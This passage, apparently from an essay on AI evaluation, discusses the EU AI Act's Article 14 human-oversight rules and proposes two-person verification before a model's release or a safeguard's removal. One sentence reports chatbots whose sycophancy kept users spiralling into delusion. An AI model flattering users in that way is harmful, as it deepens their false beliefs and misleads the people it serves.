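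The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The provision concerns systems in use and doesn't mention evaluation teams. Awareness is also a modest protection, since some people have kept spiralling into delusion after they began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

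Another paragraph of the same article would be more useful to an evaluation team. It requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A team could adopt the same rule for any verdict that would lead to a model's release or a safeguard's removal, and require at least one of the two people to be an unexposed rater.

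The EU may yet set more detailed requirements for evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the AI Office was still asking experts how independent and well qualified outside evaluators of the most powerful models should be.
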